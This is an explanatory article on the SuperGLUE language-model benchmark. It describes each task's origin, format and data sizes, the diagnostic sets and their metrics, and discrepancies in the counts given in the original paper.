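# SuperGLUE: its tasks, its small test sets, and what its scores can and cannot show

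## What SuperGLUE is and why it was made

SuperGLUE is a collection of eight English-language tests for language models, which are AI programs that learn from large amounts of text to read or write it. In one test, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, and in another it works out whom a pronoun refers to. A model's SuperGLUE score is the simple average of its eight test scores, out of 100. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues introduced the collection in *SuperGLUE* (2019) as a harder successor to GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which several of them had released a year earlier.

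Between 2019 and 2022, developers of the strongest language models competed for first place in SuperGLUE's public ranking. They have since moved on to other tests, but researchers who train smaller models still use SuperGLUE, and anyone who reads papers from those years will see its scores.

### How a benchmark suite works

SuperGLUE is a benchmark suite, a fixed collection of tests whose scores are combined into one figure. Each test, called a task, is a list of examples. An example has an input, such as a passage with a question about it, and a correct answer, called its label. To score a model, researchers run it on the inputs and compare its answers with the labels. Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is the only measure on five of the eight tasks.

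Each task's examples are split into three sets. Developers fit the model on the training set, use the development set to check whether a change has helped, and use the test set for the final score. COPA, one of the eight tasks, has 400 training, 100 development and 500 test examples.

The training, development and test sets have to stay separate because a model that has already seen an example with its answer may simply reproduce the answer, so its score on training examples is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. Development scores can mislead too. A developer who tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best development score has partly picked the version that happened to suit those examples, so the score tends to overstate how good the model is. The test set avoids both problems as long as nobody uses it to develop a model.

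For that reason the SuperGLUE organisers publish the test inputs but keep the labels private, or "held out". A team runs its model on the inputs and uploads the answers to the SuperGLUE website, which computes the score. Wang and colleagues also limited each user to two submissions a day and six a month, which makes it hard to work out the labels by trial and error. A team can then put its result on the leaderboard, a public table that ranks submitted systems by SuperGLUE score.

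Most models tested on SuperGLUE have first been pretrained, which means they have learned to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of ordinary text. One way to apply a pretrained model to a task is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains it further on the task's own training examples, adjusting its parameters (internal numerical settings) so that it learns to give the right labels. This was the standard approach in 2019. For their main reference results, the SuperGLUE team fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT, a pretrained model that Google had released in 2018, for each task.

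Few-shot prompting does not change the model's parameters. The tester puts a few solved examples in the model's input, adds the new example at the end, and reads the model's answer. With no solved examples, the method is called zero-shot. A model fine-tuned on COPA has learned from up to 400 solved examples, while a few-shot model may have seen five. The two methods therefore test models in rather different ways, even on the same test set, and a SuperGLUE score means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

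### How models caught up with GLUE

When Wang, Singh and colleagues introduced the original suite in *GLUE* (2018), researchers built most language systems for one task at a time. The GLUE team wanted to reward knowledge of language that carries over from one task to another. They collected nine tasks on single sentences or sentence pairs from existing datasets, and deliberately included some with very little training data. GLUE's largest training sets have over 360,000 examples, but RTE, a task on whether one text implies another, has about 2,500, and a pronoun task called WNLI has 634. Researchers could use a different model for each task, but the team expected that a system with no outside knowledge would do so badly on the small tasks that its average would suffer.

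Models pretrained on large amounts of text soon took the lead on GLUE, with OpenAI's GPT scoring 72.8 and BERT 80.2. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, recorded a rise in the best score from 70.0 at GLUE's launch to 83.9 on 24 May 2019. They also estimated human performance by hiring crowdworkers, who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 practice examples and scored 87.1.

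An early draft of the SuperGLUE paper put the best GLUE score at 83.8, about three points below the estimate for ordinary people. By early July 2019, while the paper was still being revised, the best score was 88.4, which is 1.3 points above that estimate. A test suite with so little room left at the top (researchers call this headroom) can no longer separate better systems from worse ones very well.

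This did not mean that models understood English as well as people do. Some of their lead came from training on the datasets. On the Quora task, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, BERT got 89.3% right, compared with 80.4% for the crowdworkers. But BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, and Nangia and Bowman found it difficult to write short instructions that matched the labels. As of May 2019, models that did well on other tasks had also learned nothing useful on WNLI. The best of them scored 65.1%, the same as always giving the most common answer, while people scored 95.9%.

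Nangia and Bowman also tested BERT with at most 500 training examples per task, and its GLUE average fell from 80.5 to 68.5. They concluded that later suites might do well to focus on learning from small training sets. SuperGLUE partly does this, since three of its eight tasks have fewer than 600 training examples, which makes them harder. Those three tasks also have few test examples, so their scores are less reliable.

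### Choosing the tasks

Wang and colleagues sent an open call to researchers in natural language processing, the field that works on computers and human language, and received about 30 proposals. They judged these by six criteria. A task had to test understanding of English. It had to be too hard for the best systems of the day but manageable for an educated English speaker without specialist knowledge, so they turned down tasks such as reading medical notes. Automatic marking had to agree with human judgement, which excluded many tasks where the system writes free text. Public training data had to exist already, and the team preferred tasks with a test set whose labels could stay private. Inputs and outputs had to be fairly simple, so that people would not spend their effort building systems for one awkward task. The licence had to let researchers use and redistribute the data.

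For each remaining proposal, the team collected two baseline scores, one from BERT and one from people. The team kept a task only if people could do it without long training and BERT scored clearly lower than they did.

This ruled out some respectable candidates. On PAWS, a set of sentence pairs built to look alike but differ in meaning, BERT reached 91.9% accuracy and the crowdworkers only 84%. On a task of judging whether a search query is a well-formed question, people beat BERT by 88.4% to 82.3%, but the team judged the gap too small. It dropped GAP, a pronoun task, for the same reason. The team acknowledged that its human scores were conservative and depended on the clarity of the instructions and the crowdworkers' effort, so a few of these tasks may have been excluded because of how their instructions were worded.

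Because of the filter, "difficult" in SuperGLUE means hard for BERT in 2019, relative to lightly trained crowdworkers. The filter therefore selected for the large gap between machines and people at launch. That gap is weak evidence of how far language models in general were from human ability, because the average excludes tasks on which BERT already did well.

The final suite has eight tasks. RTE comes from GLUE, WSC is a reworked version of GLUE's WNLI, and the other six are new.

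| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| BoolQ (Boolean Questions) | Answer a yes-or-no question about a short passage |
| CB (CommitmentBank) | Decide whether a short text implies that a statement is true, implies that it is false, or leaves it open |
| COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) | Pick the likelier cause or effect of an event from two options |
| MultiRC (Multi-Sentence Reading Comprehension) | Mark each possible answer to a question about a paragraph as true or false |
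| ReCoRD (Reading Comprehension with Commonsense Reasoning Dataset) | Fill a blank in a statement about a news article with a name from the article |
| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Decide whether one text, if true, makes a second statement true |
| WiC (Word-in-Context) | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences |
| WSC (Winograd Schema Challenge) | Decide whether a marked pronoun refers to a marked noun |

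### What the authors wanted from a single number

SuperGLUE aims to be a simple, hard-to-game measure of progress toward general-purpose language understanding. Its creators accepted any task that mainly requires understanding language and met their other criteria, expecting this to produce a varied set. They did not start from a theory of understanding or look for a dataset to test each skill on a list. A SuperGLUE score is therefore an average over a varied sample of tasks, and no particular skill is guaranteed to be tested.

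GLUE had already shown the appeal of a single score, which let researchers compare very different systems at a glance and follow progress from month to month. The SuperGLUE team kept the single score and gave each task equal weight, however much data it had. They feared that giving data-rich tasks more weight would draw research toward problems that existing methods already handled fairly well. As a result, CB, with 250 training examples, counts as much toward the final score as BoolQ, with thousands.

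The SuperGLUE paper reported that its best BERT-based system trailed the human baseline by about 20 points. It acknowledged that this gap was not massive, given that the suite kept only the hardest of the available tasks, but still predicted that the gap would be difficult to close. By October 2019, Google's T5 had scored 89.3, against a human baseline of 89.8.

### Who uses SuperGLUE now

Competition for the top of the SuperGLUE leaderboard seems to have ended in 2022. *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, a page on the third-party benchmark tracker CodeSOTA, lists Vega v2 as the highest entry, with 91.3 in October 2022, just ahead of Google's ST-MoE-32B, with 91.2 in February. The page describes the official leaderboard as having had no meaningful new submissions since late 2022, and the suite as effectively retired. Its table contains errors, such as ranking T5's 89.3 above the human score of 89.8. Its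 dates are still plausible, because the leading models had already passed the human baseline and developers of the largest models had little to gain from another submission.

Small and mid-sized models still score far below the ceiling on SuperGLUE. In *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, Peña and Herbold (2026) used the benchmark, without ReCoRD, to check whether extra training on software engineering text, such as bug reports and developer discussions, damages a model's general command of English. Their models, which ranged from 108 million to 7.2 billion parameters, averaged 61.9% before the extra training, and the best, Llama 3.2 3B, reached 71.9%. The average was about the same afterward.

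Peña and Herbold take their results as confirmation that SuperGLUE "still poses a challenge" for models of different sizes, but a good part of the difficulty they found probably comes from their set-up. Their large BERT averaged 57.4%, while the large BERT that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned in 2019 averaged 72.2 on the development sets. Leaving out ReCoRD hardly changes the 2019 figure. Peña and Herbold used much the same fine-tuning recipe for every model, and about a fifth of the resulting SuperGLUE classifiers had ill-defined confusion matrices, which usually means that there was at least one possible answer the classifier never chose.

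Other researchers use only part of the suite. The 2026 BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on no more text than a child might plausibly encounter, includes BoolQ, MultiRC, RTE and WSC among its fine-tuning tasks, along with three tasks from GLUE. Meyer (2026), in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, entered models trained on 10 million and 100 million words and compared them with standard designs trained on the same text. The best model averaged 70.9 over the seven tasks, where always giving the most common answer would score 57.7. On WSC, however, six of the eight models scored exactly 63.46, less than two points above the score for always giving the most common answer, so the task barely works as a test for models this small.

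Some teams use SuperGLUE without fine-tuning their models on it. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters from scratch, varied how much text each could process at once during training, and tested them zero-shot. At all four model sizes, SuperGLUE accuracy rose as this window grew to about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and fell beyond that. The study used SuperGLUE as a broad measure to compare closely matched models with each other, not with people.

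Zero-shot scores from small models can also be so close to chance that they show little. In *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks* (2026), models with 500 million and 1 billion parameters scored between 47.3 and 50.0 on WiC, where random guessing scores about 50. According to the paper, the new training method helps on tasks that depend on sentence structure, such as MultiRC. With the method, the MultiRC score rose from 48.6 to 53.3 at the smaller size but fell from 53.9 to 51.1 at the larger size.

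Even GLUE is still used. *UltraBERT* (2026) fine-tunes a new encoder, a type of model that people mostly use to classify or search text, on GLUE and compares it with BERT and several later encoders.

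## The eight tasks and the two diagnostic sets

SuperGLUE's tasks come from datasets that other researchers had built, often for a narrower purpose. The SuperGLUE team changed the format or the selection of examples in several datasets, so a task's original paper does not always describe the version in SuperGLUE.

### BoolQ

In BoolQ, the model reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and answers a yes-or-no question about it. For example, if the paragraph says that Harrow Point Lighthouse has stood empty since its keepers left in 1971, the answer to "does anyone live in harrow point lighthouse" is no. The questions typically lack capital letters because people typed them into Google.

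Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) started *BoolQ* with anonymised search queries. They kept queries that were long enough, began with a word such as "is", "did" or "can", and had a Wikipedia page among Google's first five results. Before seeing the page, an annotator judged whether the question was clear and asked for a fact. If so, the annotator searched the article for a passage that answered the question and marked the answer as yes or no. About 13,000 of the 16,000 questions came from this process, and the rest came from Natural Questions, an earlier dataset built in much the same way. Only one annotator labelled each example. Three of the authors checked 110 examples and agreed with 90% of the answers.

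The people who typed BoolQ's questions wanted to know the answer and had not read the passage. In some other datasets, paid workers read a text and then write statements about it, which a reader can often settle by matching words. Clark and colleagues sorted a sample of BoolQ questions by the reasoning they required, and the passage directly stated or denied the answer in only 38.7% of them. Some of the others needed outside knowledge. For example, a question may ask whether a series was filmed in the White House when the passage says it was filmed in Toronto. In 6.6% of cases, the reader had to infer the answer from what the passage left out. For example, if an athlete's daughter had made the Olympic team, a passage about her skating career would have mentioned it.

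Clark and colleagues suggest two reasons why ordinary questions are this hard. People usually ask for simple facts directly ("when was Obama born?") and save yes-or-no questions for more complicated matters. Negative statements are also rare in both the questions and the passages, so to answer "no", a reader usually has to notice that one positive statement rules out another, as "has stood empty" rules out "someone lives there".

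Yes is the correct answer to 62% of BoolQ's training questions. A system that always answers yes therefore scores about 62%, so a score in the sixties shows very little.

### CB

CB is short for CommitmentBank, which began as a linguistics project, unrelated to testing language models, on what a listener can conclude from a clause inside a larger sentence. Jiang and de Marneffe give an example in *Do You Know That Florence Is Packed with Visitors?* If a speaker called Mary asks "Do you know that Florence is packed with visitors?", the listener gathers that she believes it is, but not if she asks "Do you think that Florence is packed with visitors?" Linguists call the part after "that" an embedded clause, and they describe Mary as committed to it in the first case.

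According to a long-standing theory, verbs such as "know", "realise" and "notice" signal that the speaker accepts the embedded clause, even when the sentence is a question or contains "not", "may" or "if", but verbs such as "think" and "believe" do not. To test this on real language, the linguists de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, in *The CommitmentBank*, collected 1,200 short passages from the Wall Street Journal, British fiction and transcribed conversations. Each passage ends with a sentence that has an embedded clause under a negation, a question, a conditional or a word of possibility. At least eight English speakers then rated how certain the speaker or writer seemed to be about the clause, from +3 (certain that it is true) to −3 (certain that it is false).

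The theory did only moderately well. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, verb type scored 0.126, and the grammatical person of the verb's subject ("I", "you" or someone else) scored 0.124. Raters' judgments could also differ for the same verb. They agreed unanimously that a speaker who asked "Did you know" about the egg-laying habits of wasps was certain of the fact, but they did not see that certainty in "How do you know the baby was born here?" In about two thirds of the 982 passages that de Marneffe and colleagues analysed, raters disagreed about whether the speaker accepted the clause as true.

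SuperGLUE needed a single correct label for each example, so most of this disagreement had to go. Jiang and de Marneffe (2019), in *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference*, describe the conversion. The passage became the premise, and the embedded clause became the statement to judge, known as the hypothesis. If at least 80% of the ratings fell between 1 and 3, the label was entailment. If at least 80% fell between −3 and −1, it was contradiction, and if at least 80% were exactly 0, it was neutral. The researchers discarded every passage that met none of these conditions, which left 556 of the original 1,200. (The description of the data on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, gives the cutoff as 0.85, but the SuperGLUE paper also has 80%.)

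CB's labels record what the speaker appears to believe, which is a looser relation than one text making another true. If the premise is "Leila put down the phone. She hadn't realised that the shop closed on Mondays." and the hypothesis is "the shop closed on Mondays", the label is entailment. If a speaker says "I don't think the shop closes on Mondays", the label for "the shop closes on Mondays" is contradiction, even though the speaker might be wrong.

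Only 37 of the 556 examples are neutral. The conversion rule is probably part of the reason, since a neutral label required nearly all raters to choose one exact point on the scale, while each of the other two labels allowed any of three points. Because a model could get every neutral example wrong and still have high accuracy, SuperGLUE also scores CB by macro-averaged F1, which gives the three labels equal weight.

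In CB the hypothesis comes directly from the passage. In some older entailment datasets, annotators wrote the hypotheses and left clues to the label in their wording. For example, a "not" in the hypothesis often meant contradiction. Jiang and de Marneffe found no such clues in CB's hypotheses, although some phrases in the premises correlate with particular labels.

### COPA

Each COPA question consists of a one-sentence premise and two possible causes or effects, and the model has to pick the more plausible one. For example, the premise might be "The kitchen filled with smoke", the question "What was the cause of this?", and the options "Someone forgot the toast under the grill" and "Someone washed the dishes".

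Roemmele, Bejan and Gordon introduced COPA in 2011, with 1,000 questions that they wrote by hand on topics from blogs and an encyclopedia of photography. In *SemEval-2012 Task 7*, Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012) explain that, unlike in textual entailment, neither option has to follow from the premise, and both should be conceivable. For example, a kitchen could fill with smoke while someone washed the dishes. The reader has to use ordinary knowledge of how things happen to judge which option is more likely to be linked to the premise.

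The creators gave the questions to two raters, who disagreed on 26 of the 1,000. They replaced those 26 with new questions on which the raters agreed. They also randomized the position of the correct option, so random guessing should score about 50%.

COPA originally had no training set, only 500 development and 500 test questions, so competitors had to find causal knowledge elsewhere. The early systems mostly counted how often words from the premise appeared near words from each option in large text collections. They scored between 58.8% and 65.4%, while people scored about 99%. Gordon and colleagues doubted that a system could easily get the necessary information from large amounts of text, and suggested that it might need automated reasoning.

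Later results weakened that doubt. SuperGLUE uses most of COPA's questions outside the test set for training, so a model can learn the task from examples. BERT, pretrained on ordinary text and fine-tuned on these questions, reached 70.6% on the test set, and Wang and colleagues list an outside result of 84.4% as of May 2019.

### MultiRC

MultiRC tests whether a model can combine information from different sentences. The model reads a paragraph and a question, then marks each of several possible answers as true or false. For example, a paragraph might include the sentences "Ines runs the bakery on Dock Street. Her brother usually drives the van. On Friday the van broke down, so she delivered the bread by bicycle." The question is "Who delivered the bread on Friday?", and the options are "Ines", "her brother", "the woman who runs the bakery" and "the van driver". "Ines" and "the woman who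 runs the bakery" are both true, but the last sentence alone is not enough to find them, because it refers to Ines only as "she".

Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Beyond the Surface*, took 871 paragraphs from seven kinds of text: news, Wikipedia, articles on law and society, articles on history and anthropology, elementary-school science textbooks, reports on the 9/11 attacks, and fiction. They had crowdworkers write questions that could not be answered from a single sentence, and list the sentences needed to answer each one.

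Instructions alone did not produce questions that needed several sentences to answer, so the team showed other workers each question with just one of its listed sentences. If most of them said they could answer it from any one sentence, the team dropped the question. This left 5,825 of 9,872 questions. The team also ran a similar check on about 60 questions from MCTest, an older reading dataset whose creators had marked them as needing several sentences, and found that about half could be answered from one.

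Another group of workers wrote as many right and wrong answers to each question as they could think of, and a different group checked them. A MultiRC question has an average of 5.44 possible answers, of which 2.58 are correct, but the number of correct answers varies. The reader therefore has to decide whether each answer is true, and can't just eliminate weak options and pick the best one left, as in an ordinary multiple-choice test. Only about 35% of the correct answers appear word for word in the paragraph, and many answers are paraphrases or combinations of facts.

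The SuperGLUE team liked this format because the model can judge each pair of question and answer as a separate true-or-false example. But the answers to one question can depend heavily on each other. Wang and colleagues print a development question about whether a girl's sick friend recovered, and its answers include "Yes" and "Yes, she recovered", which must both be true or both be false. MultiRC is scored by F1 over all the individual answers and by exact match, which gives credit for a question only when the model marks every one of its answers correctly.

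### ReCoRD

In ReCoRD, the model reads part of a CNN or Daily Mail article and a statement, with one name missing, about the same story. It has to fill the gap with a name from the article. This kind of fill-in-the-blank question is called a cloze question.

Suppose the article reports that Rosa Pell, the mayor of Lyndham, opened a bridge on Tuesday while Tomas Weir, who designed it, watched from the bank. The article later calls him Weir. The statement to complete is "'The drawings sat on my desk for six years,' said ____." The article doesn't identify the speaker, but the designer is much more likely than the mayor to have had the drawings on his desk. Both "Tomas Weir" and "Weir" count as correct, because SuperGLUE accepts any form of the name that the article uses for the right person or place.

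The task mixes reading comprehension and common sense. The reader has to keep track of who is who, which can be difficult in a news story with a dozen names, and then work out which of them fits the gap. The released data files list the names in each article and mark where each one occurs, so a model does not have to find the candidates itself.

### RTE

In RTE, the model reads a short text and a statement, and decides whether the text, if true, makes the statement true. SuperGLUE uses GLUE's version, which combines data from the first, second, third and fifth annual competitions on recognising textual entailment. The texts are mostly from news and Wikipedia.

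If the text reports that the ferry company Norda cancelled its Tuesday sailings, then "Norda did not sail on Tuesday" follows from it, but "Norda refunded its passengers" does not. The only two labels are entailment and not_entailment, and not_entailment covers both statements that the text contradicts and statements that it leaves open.

This makes it easy to misread an example. In one development example, the text reports the death of Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, and the statement is "Christopher Reeve had an accident". The label is not_entailment, printed as "False" in the SuperGLUE paper. Reeve did have a well-known accident, a fall from a horse, but the text doesn't imply it. A model that knows about the accident could get this example wrong by judging whether the statement is true instead of whether the text implies it.

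Some outside knowledge is still allowed. Wang and colleagues' instructions for crowdworkers on SuperGLUE's diagnostic sets, which also use textual entailment, include an example in which "Murphy recently decided to move to London" implies that Murphy decided to move to England. Background knowledge, such as the location of London, can link the text to the statement, but it cannot replace the text, as it would in the Reeve example. Telling these two uses apart is partly a matter of judgement.

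RTE was one of the GLUE tasks that gained most from pretraining. The best accuracy was about 56%, close to guessing, when GLUE launched in 2018, and had risen to 86.3% by mid-2019. The SuperGLUE team kept the task because people still scored nearly eight points higher.

### WiC

WiC (Word-in-Context) gives the model two short sentences that share a word with several meanings, and the model decides whether the word has the same meaning in both. For "pitch", the sentences might be "The pitch of the roof lets the snow slide off" and "The singer's pitch wavered in the last verse", and the answer would be no. For "roof", they might be "They mended the roof before winter" and "Rain drummed on the roof all night", and the answer would be yes.

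The sentences in WiC come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning; VerbNet, which does something similar for verbs; and Wiktionary, an online dictionary. These works give example sentences for each sense of a word, and WiC's labels are based on that information. The correct answers therefore depend on how dictionary editors separated the senses, which is not always how an ordinary reader would separate them.

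It also means that the answers to many test examples are, in effect, public, because a system could look up both sentences in WordNet and check whether they are listed under the same sense. This is presumably why SuperGLUE's rules forbid any use of these sense-labelled sentences, though the organisers have to rely largely on teams to be honest.

### WSC

The Winograd Schema Challenge, which Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed in 2012, tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, a problem linguists call coreference resolution. The sentences are built so that grammar gives no help. In "Omar lent Felix an umbrella because he had two", "he" is Omar. If the last word changes to "none", "he" becomes Felix. A system needs to know something about umbrellas and lending to get both right.

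In the original challenge, the system chose the right noun from a list. GLUE turned this into an entailment task called WNLI, in which the system read the sentence and a second one stating what the pronoun supposedly referred to, then decided whether the second followed from the first. Sentences in WNLI's training set often reappeared in its development set with a different second sentence and the opposite label. The training set was small enough to memorise easily, and a model that did so could score far below chance on the development set.

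In SuperGLUE's version, each example is a text with one marked pronoun and one marked noun, and the model decides whether the pronoun refers to that noun. When "he" and "Felix" are marked in the umbrella sentence, the answer is no if Omar had two and yes if Felix had none. No sentence appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets.

According to the description on Hugging Face, SuperGLUE dropped the choice between nouns because a list of options lets a system use strategies that have little to do with the link between pronoun and noun, such as eliminating the least likely candidate. With a yes-or-no question, the system has to judge one link at a time. But the change also lets a system get 65.1% on the test set by always answering no, slightly more than the 64.3% BERT got in the 2019 baselines. "No" is the correct answer for about 65% of the development and test examples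 but only 52% of the training examples.

The test set also differs from the other two in content. The training and development examples come from the original Winograd sentences and a related collection, where changing one word can change the answer. The test examples come from fiction books. They contain more nouns, so the model has more candidates to rule out, but according to the same description they have little or no ambiguity. A WSC test score therefore mostly measures how well a model tracks pronouns in ordinary stories, and the model's development score may not predict it very well.

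Hugging Face hosts two copies of the WSC data. The second, called wsc.fixed, corrects examples in which the marked words did not exactly match any words in the text. Such mismatches can cause errors in a program that searches for the marked words.

### The diagnostic sets

SuperGLUE also includes two diagnostic sets, which researchers use to look for particular weaknesses in a model. These sets do not count toward the score. Both consist of textual entailment examples with RTE's two labels, and neither has a training set.

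#### AX-b

AX-b, the broad-coverage diagnostic, has 1,104 sentence pairs that experts wrote for GLUE. Each pair has tags for the linguistic features or kinds of knowledge that decide its label, so researchers can see whether a model does badly on, say, double negation. The pairs had three labels in GLUE, but the SuperGLUE team merged two of them, contradiction and neutral, into not_entailment. The team asks entrants to run their RTE model on the pairs.

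Another feature is downward monotonicity. Usually a statement stays true when a specific term is replaced with a more general one, so "Ana bought a red bicycle" implies "Ana bought a bicycle". Words like "no" reverse the direction. "Ana has no bicycle" implies "Ana has no red bicycle", but not the other way around, since she might have a blue one. On GLUE's version of the set, some submitted systems scored below chance on this feature. A plausible explanation is that they had learned the usual direction and applied it everywhere.

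SuperGLUE scores AX-b by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). To calculate it, treat entailment as the positive label and count the true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The MCC ranges from −1, when every answer is wrong, to 1, when every answer is right. Suppose that 40 of 100 pairs are entailments, and a model correctly labels 30 of these and 45 of the other 60. Its accuracy is 75%, and its MCC is (30 × 45 − 15 × 10) / √(45 × 40 × 60 × 55), or about 0.49. A system that always answers not_entailment has an accuracy of 60%, but it has no true or false positives, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero and the MCC is set to zero by convention.

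Wang and colleagues multiply the coefficient by 100. On that scale, people scored 77 and BERT 23. BERT's score rose to 38 when the team trained it on MultiNLI, a large set of entailment examples, before training it on RTE. An AX-b score therefore depends a good deal on what the model had already learned about entailment, and a low score does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge a particular tag describes.

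#### AX-g

AX-g, also called Winogender, tests for gender bias. Its 356 examples form pairs that are identical except for the gender of a pronoun. For example, the two premises in a pair could be "The accountant phoned the client because she had found an error" and "The accountant phoned the client because he had found an error". Both have the hypothesis "The accountant had found an error" and the label entailment. If a model answers correctly for "he" but not for "she", the pronoun's gender has changed its answer.

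The Winogender diagnostic has two scores, accuracy and the gender parity score, which is the percentage of pairs where the model gives the same answer to both examples. The parity score does not depend on whether the answers are correct. A system that always answers not_entailment gives the same answer to both examples in all 178 pairs, so its parity score is 100, but its accuracy is 50% because half of the examples are entailments.

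The baselines in the SuperGLUE paper show why a reader needs both figures. BERT had a parity score of 97.8 but an accuracy of 51.7%, barely above chance, so its parity score can't be used to judge its bias. People scored 99.3 for parity and 99.7% for accuracy. The paper's results table lists parity before accuracy, and a reader who swaps them will think that BERT nearly solved the task.

A model with high scores on both measures may still be biased in ways that AX-g does not cover. Wang and colleagues say the test can show that bias is present but not that it is absent. It covers only one kind of sentence and has no examples with "they" as a singular pronoun.

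### Where the tasks overlap

Wang and colleagues class BoolQ, COPA, MultiRC and ReCoRD as question answering, CB and RTE as entailment, WiC as word meaning and WSC as coreference. But COPA has no passage to read, and its questions are more like WSC's, which also depend on everyday knowledge. The table groups the tasks by main skill instead.

| Main skill | Task | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
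| Entailment | RTE | One of two labels |
| Entailment | CB | One of three labels |
| Understanding a passage | BoolQ | Yes or no |
| Understanding a passage | MultiRC | True or false for each possible answer |
| Understanding a passage, with common sense | ReCoRD | A name from the article |
| Common sense about causes | COPA | One of two options |
| Common sense about pronouns | WSC | Yes or no |
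| Word meaning | WiC | Yes or no |

CB and RTE, the two entailment tasks, make up a quarter of the SuperGLUE score. BoolQ is a question-answering task, but it resembles them because a model has to decide whether the passage implies what the question asks about. Clark and colleagues found that extra training on entailment data improved BoolQ results more than extra training on other question-answering data. Their best system, a BERT model trained on MultiNLI and then on BoolQ, reached 80.4% accuracy.

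The same overlap appears in the SuperGLUE baselines. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI before fine-tuning it on BoolQ, CB and RTE, and its scores rose by 1.6, 7.9 and 7.4 points. They used a different dataset before COPA, where the score rose by 3.2 points, and added no extra training for the other four tasks. The overall SuperGLUE score rose from 69.0 to 71.5. About 2.1 of those 2.5 points came from MultiNLI, which trains only one skill.

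## How many examples each task has, and which to test on

Each task counts for an eighth of the SuperGLUE score, but ReCoRD has 10,000 test examples and WSC has only 146. A score on a small test set depends more on luck, so readers need the right counts. The SuperGLUE paper gets one of them wrong by a factor of ten.

The table below compares the data files that Hugging Face hosts with the figures that Wang and colleagues printed in 2019.

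| Task | Training, files | Training, paper | Development, files | Development, paper | Test, files | Test, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 9,427 | 3,270 | 3,270 | 3,245 | 3,245 |
| CB | 250 | 250 | 56 | 57 | 250 | 250 |
| COPA | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| MultiRC | 27,243 | 5,100 | 4,848 | 953 | 9,693 | 1,800 |
| ReCoRD | 100,730 | 101k | 10,000 | 10k | 10,000 | 10k |
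| RTE | 2,490 | 2,500 | 277 | 278 | 3,000 | 300 |
| WiC | 5,428 | 6,000 | 638 | 638 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| WSC | 554 | 554 | 104 | 104 | 146 | 146 |

### RTE, CB and WiC

RTE's test set has 3,000 examples. The 300 in the SuperGLUE paper is almost certainly missing a zero. SuperGLUE uses GLUE's RTE data unchanged, and the GLUE paper lists 3,000 test examples. Nangia and Bowman sampled 500 of those for their human baseline, which would be impossible with a set of 300. A test set of 3,000 also fits the total size of RTE, which *EmbBERT* (2025), a paper on running a language model in under 2 megabytes of memory, gives as 5,770 examples. The three sets in the released files add up to 5,767.

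Only ReCoRD, MultiRC and BoolQ have larger test sets than RTE. The printed figure is wrong and makes RTE's test set look small, like those of CB and WSC. RTE's development set is small, with 277 examples.

Even that number varies from paper to paper. Wang and colleagues give 278, and *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives 276. The SuperGLUE baselines show that the correct number is 277. A system that always gives the more common answer scored 52.7% on this set, which matches 146 correct answers out of 277 but no whole number of correct answers out of 276 or 278.

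The same check supports a count of 56 for CB's development set. Always choosing the most common label scored 50.0% there, which is possible with 56 examples but not with 57. The three released sets also add up to 556, the number of passages that Jiang and de Marneffe kept from the CommitmentBank.

Wang and colleagues list 6,000 training examples for WiC, but the released set has 5,428, which is too few to round to 6,000. They do not explain the difference, which does not affect how models are scored.

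### Three ways to count MultiRC

An "example" in MultiRC can be a paragraph, a question or a single answer option. Wang and colleagues describe 5,100, 953 and 1,800 in their table caption as the total numbers of answers to 456, 83 and 166 questions. That cannot be right, because MultiRC questions have 5.44 possible answers on average, so 83 questions would have about 450 answers, not 953.

Khashabi and colleagues, who built MultiRC, counted 871 paragraphs and 9,872 questions. *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) breaks these down into 456 training, 83 development and 332 test paragraphs, with 5,131, 953 and 3,788 questions respectively. Both sets of numbers add up to the original totals. The SuperGLUE caption therefore mislabels paragraphs as questions and questions as answers. For the released files, the example counts are numbers of answer options.

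| MultiRC in SuperGLUE | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 456 | 83 | 166 |
| Questions | 5,131 | 953 | about 1,800 |
| Answer options | 27,243 | 4,848 | 9,693 |

SuperGLUE's test set for MultiRC has only half of that dataset's 332 test paragraphs. The researchers who built MultiRC planned to release their test data in four stages, so that people would not gradually fit their systems to it. According to the dataset's web page, CogComp's *MultiRC*, the first two stages became part of SuperGLUE in May 2019. The human score and the best outside result that Wang and colleagues list for MultiRC cover only part of this test set.

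The task's two measures use the same data, but F1 is computed over 9,693 answers and exact match over about 1,800 questions. Because the answers to one question often depend on each other, F1 is based on less evidence than 9,693 independent answers would provide.

Many MultiRC questions can be answered from a single sentence. Only 5,825 questions passed Khashabi and colleagues' check that no single sentence was enough, but the training and development sets alone have 6,084, so the released data must include questions that failed. *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension* reports that 59.2% of the questions need several sentences.

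### Why some sets are so small

The SuperGLUE team wanted to avoid the risks of newly created datasets, so the size of each task depended mostly on what earlier researchers had collected. COPA, for example, has only the 1,000 questions its creators wrote by hand.

CB is small because the 80% agreement rule removed 644 of the CommitmentBank's 1,200 passages, including some that were not very controversial. For example, it removed one passage because only six of the eight raters (75%) chose 0, meaning not certain either way. The other two chose 1 and −2.

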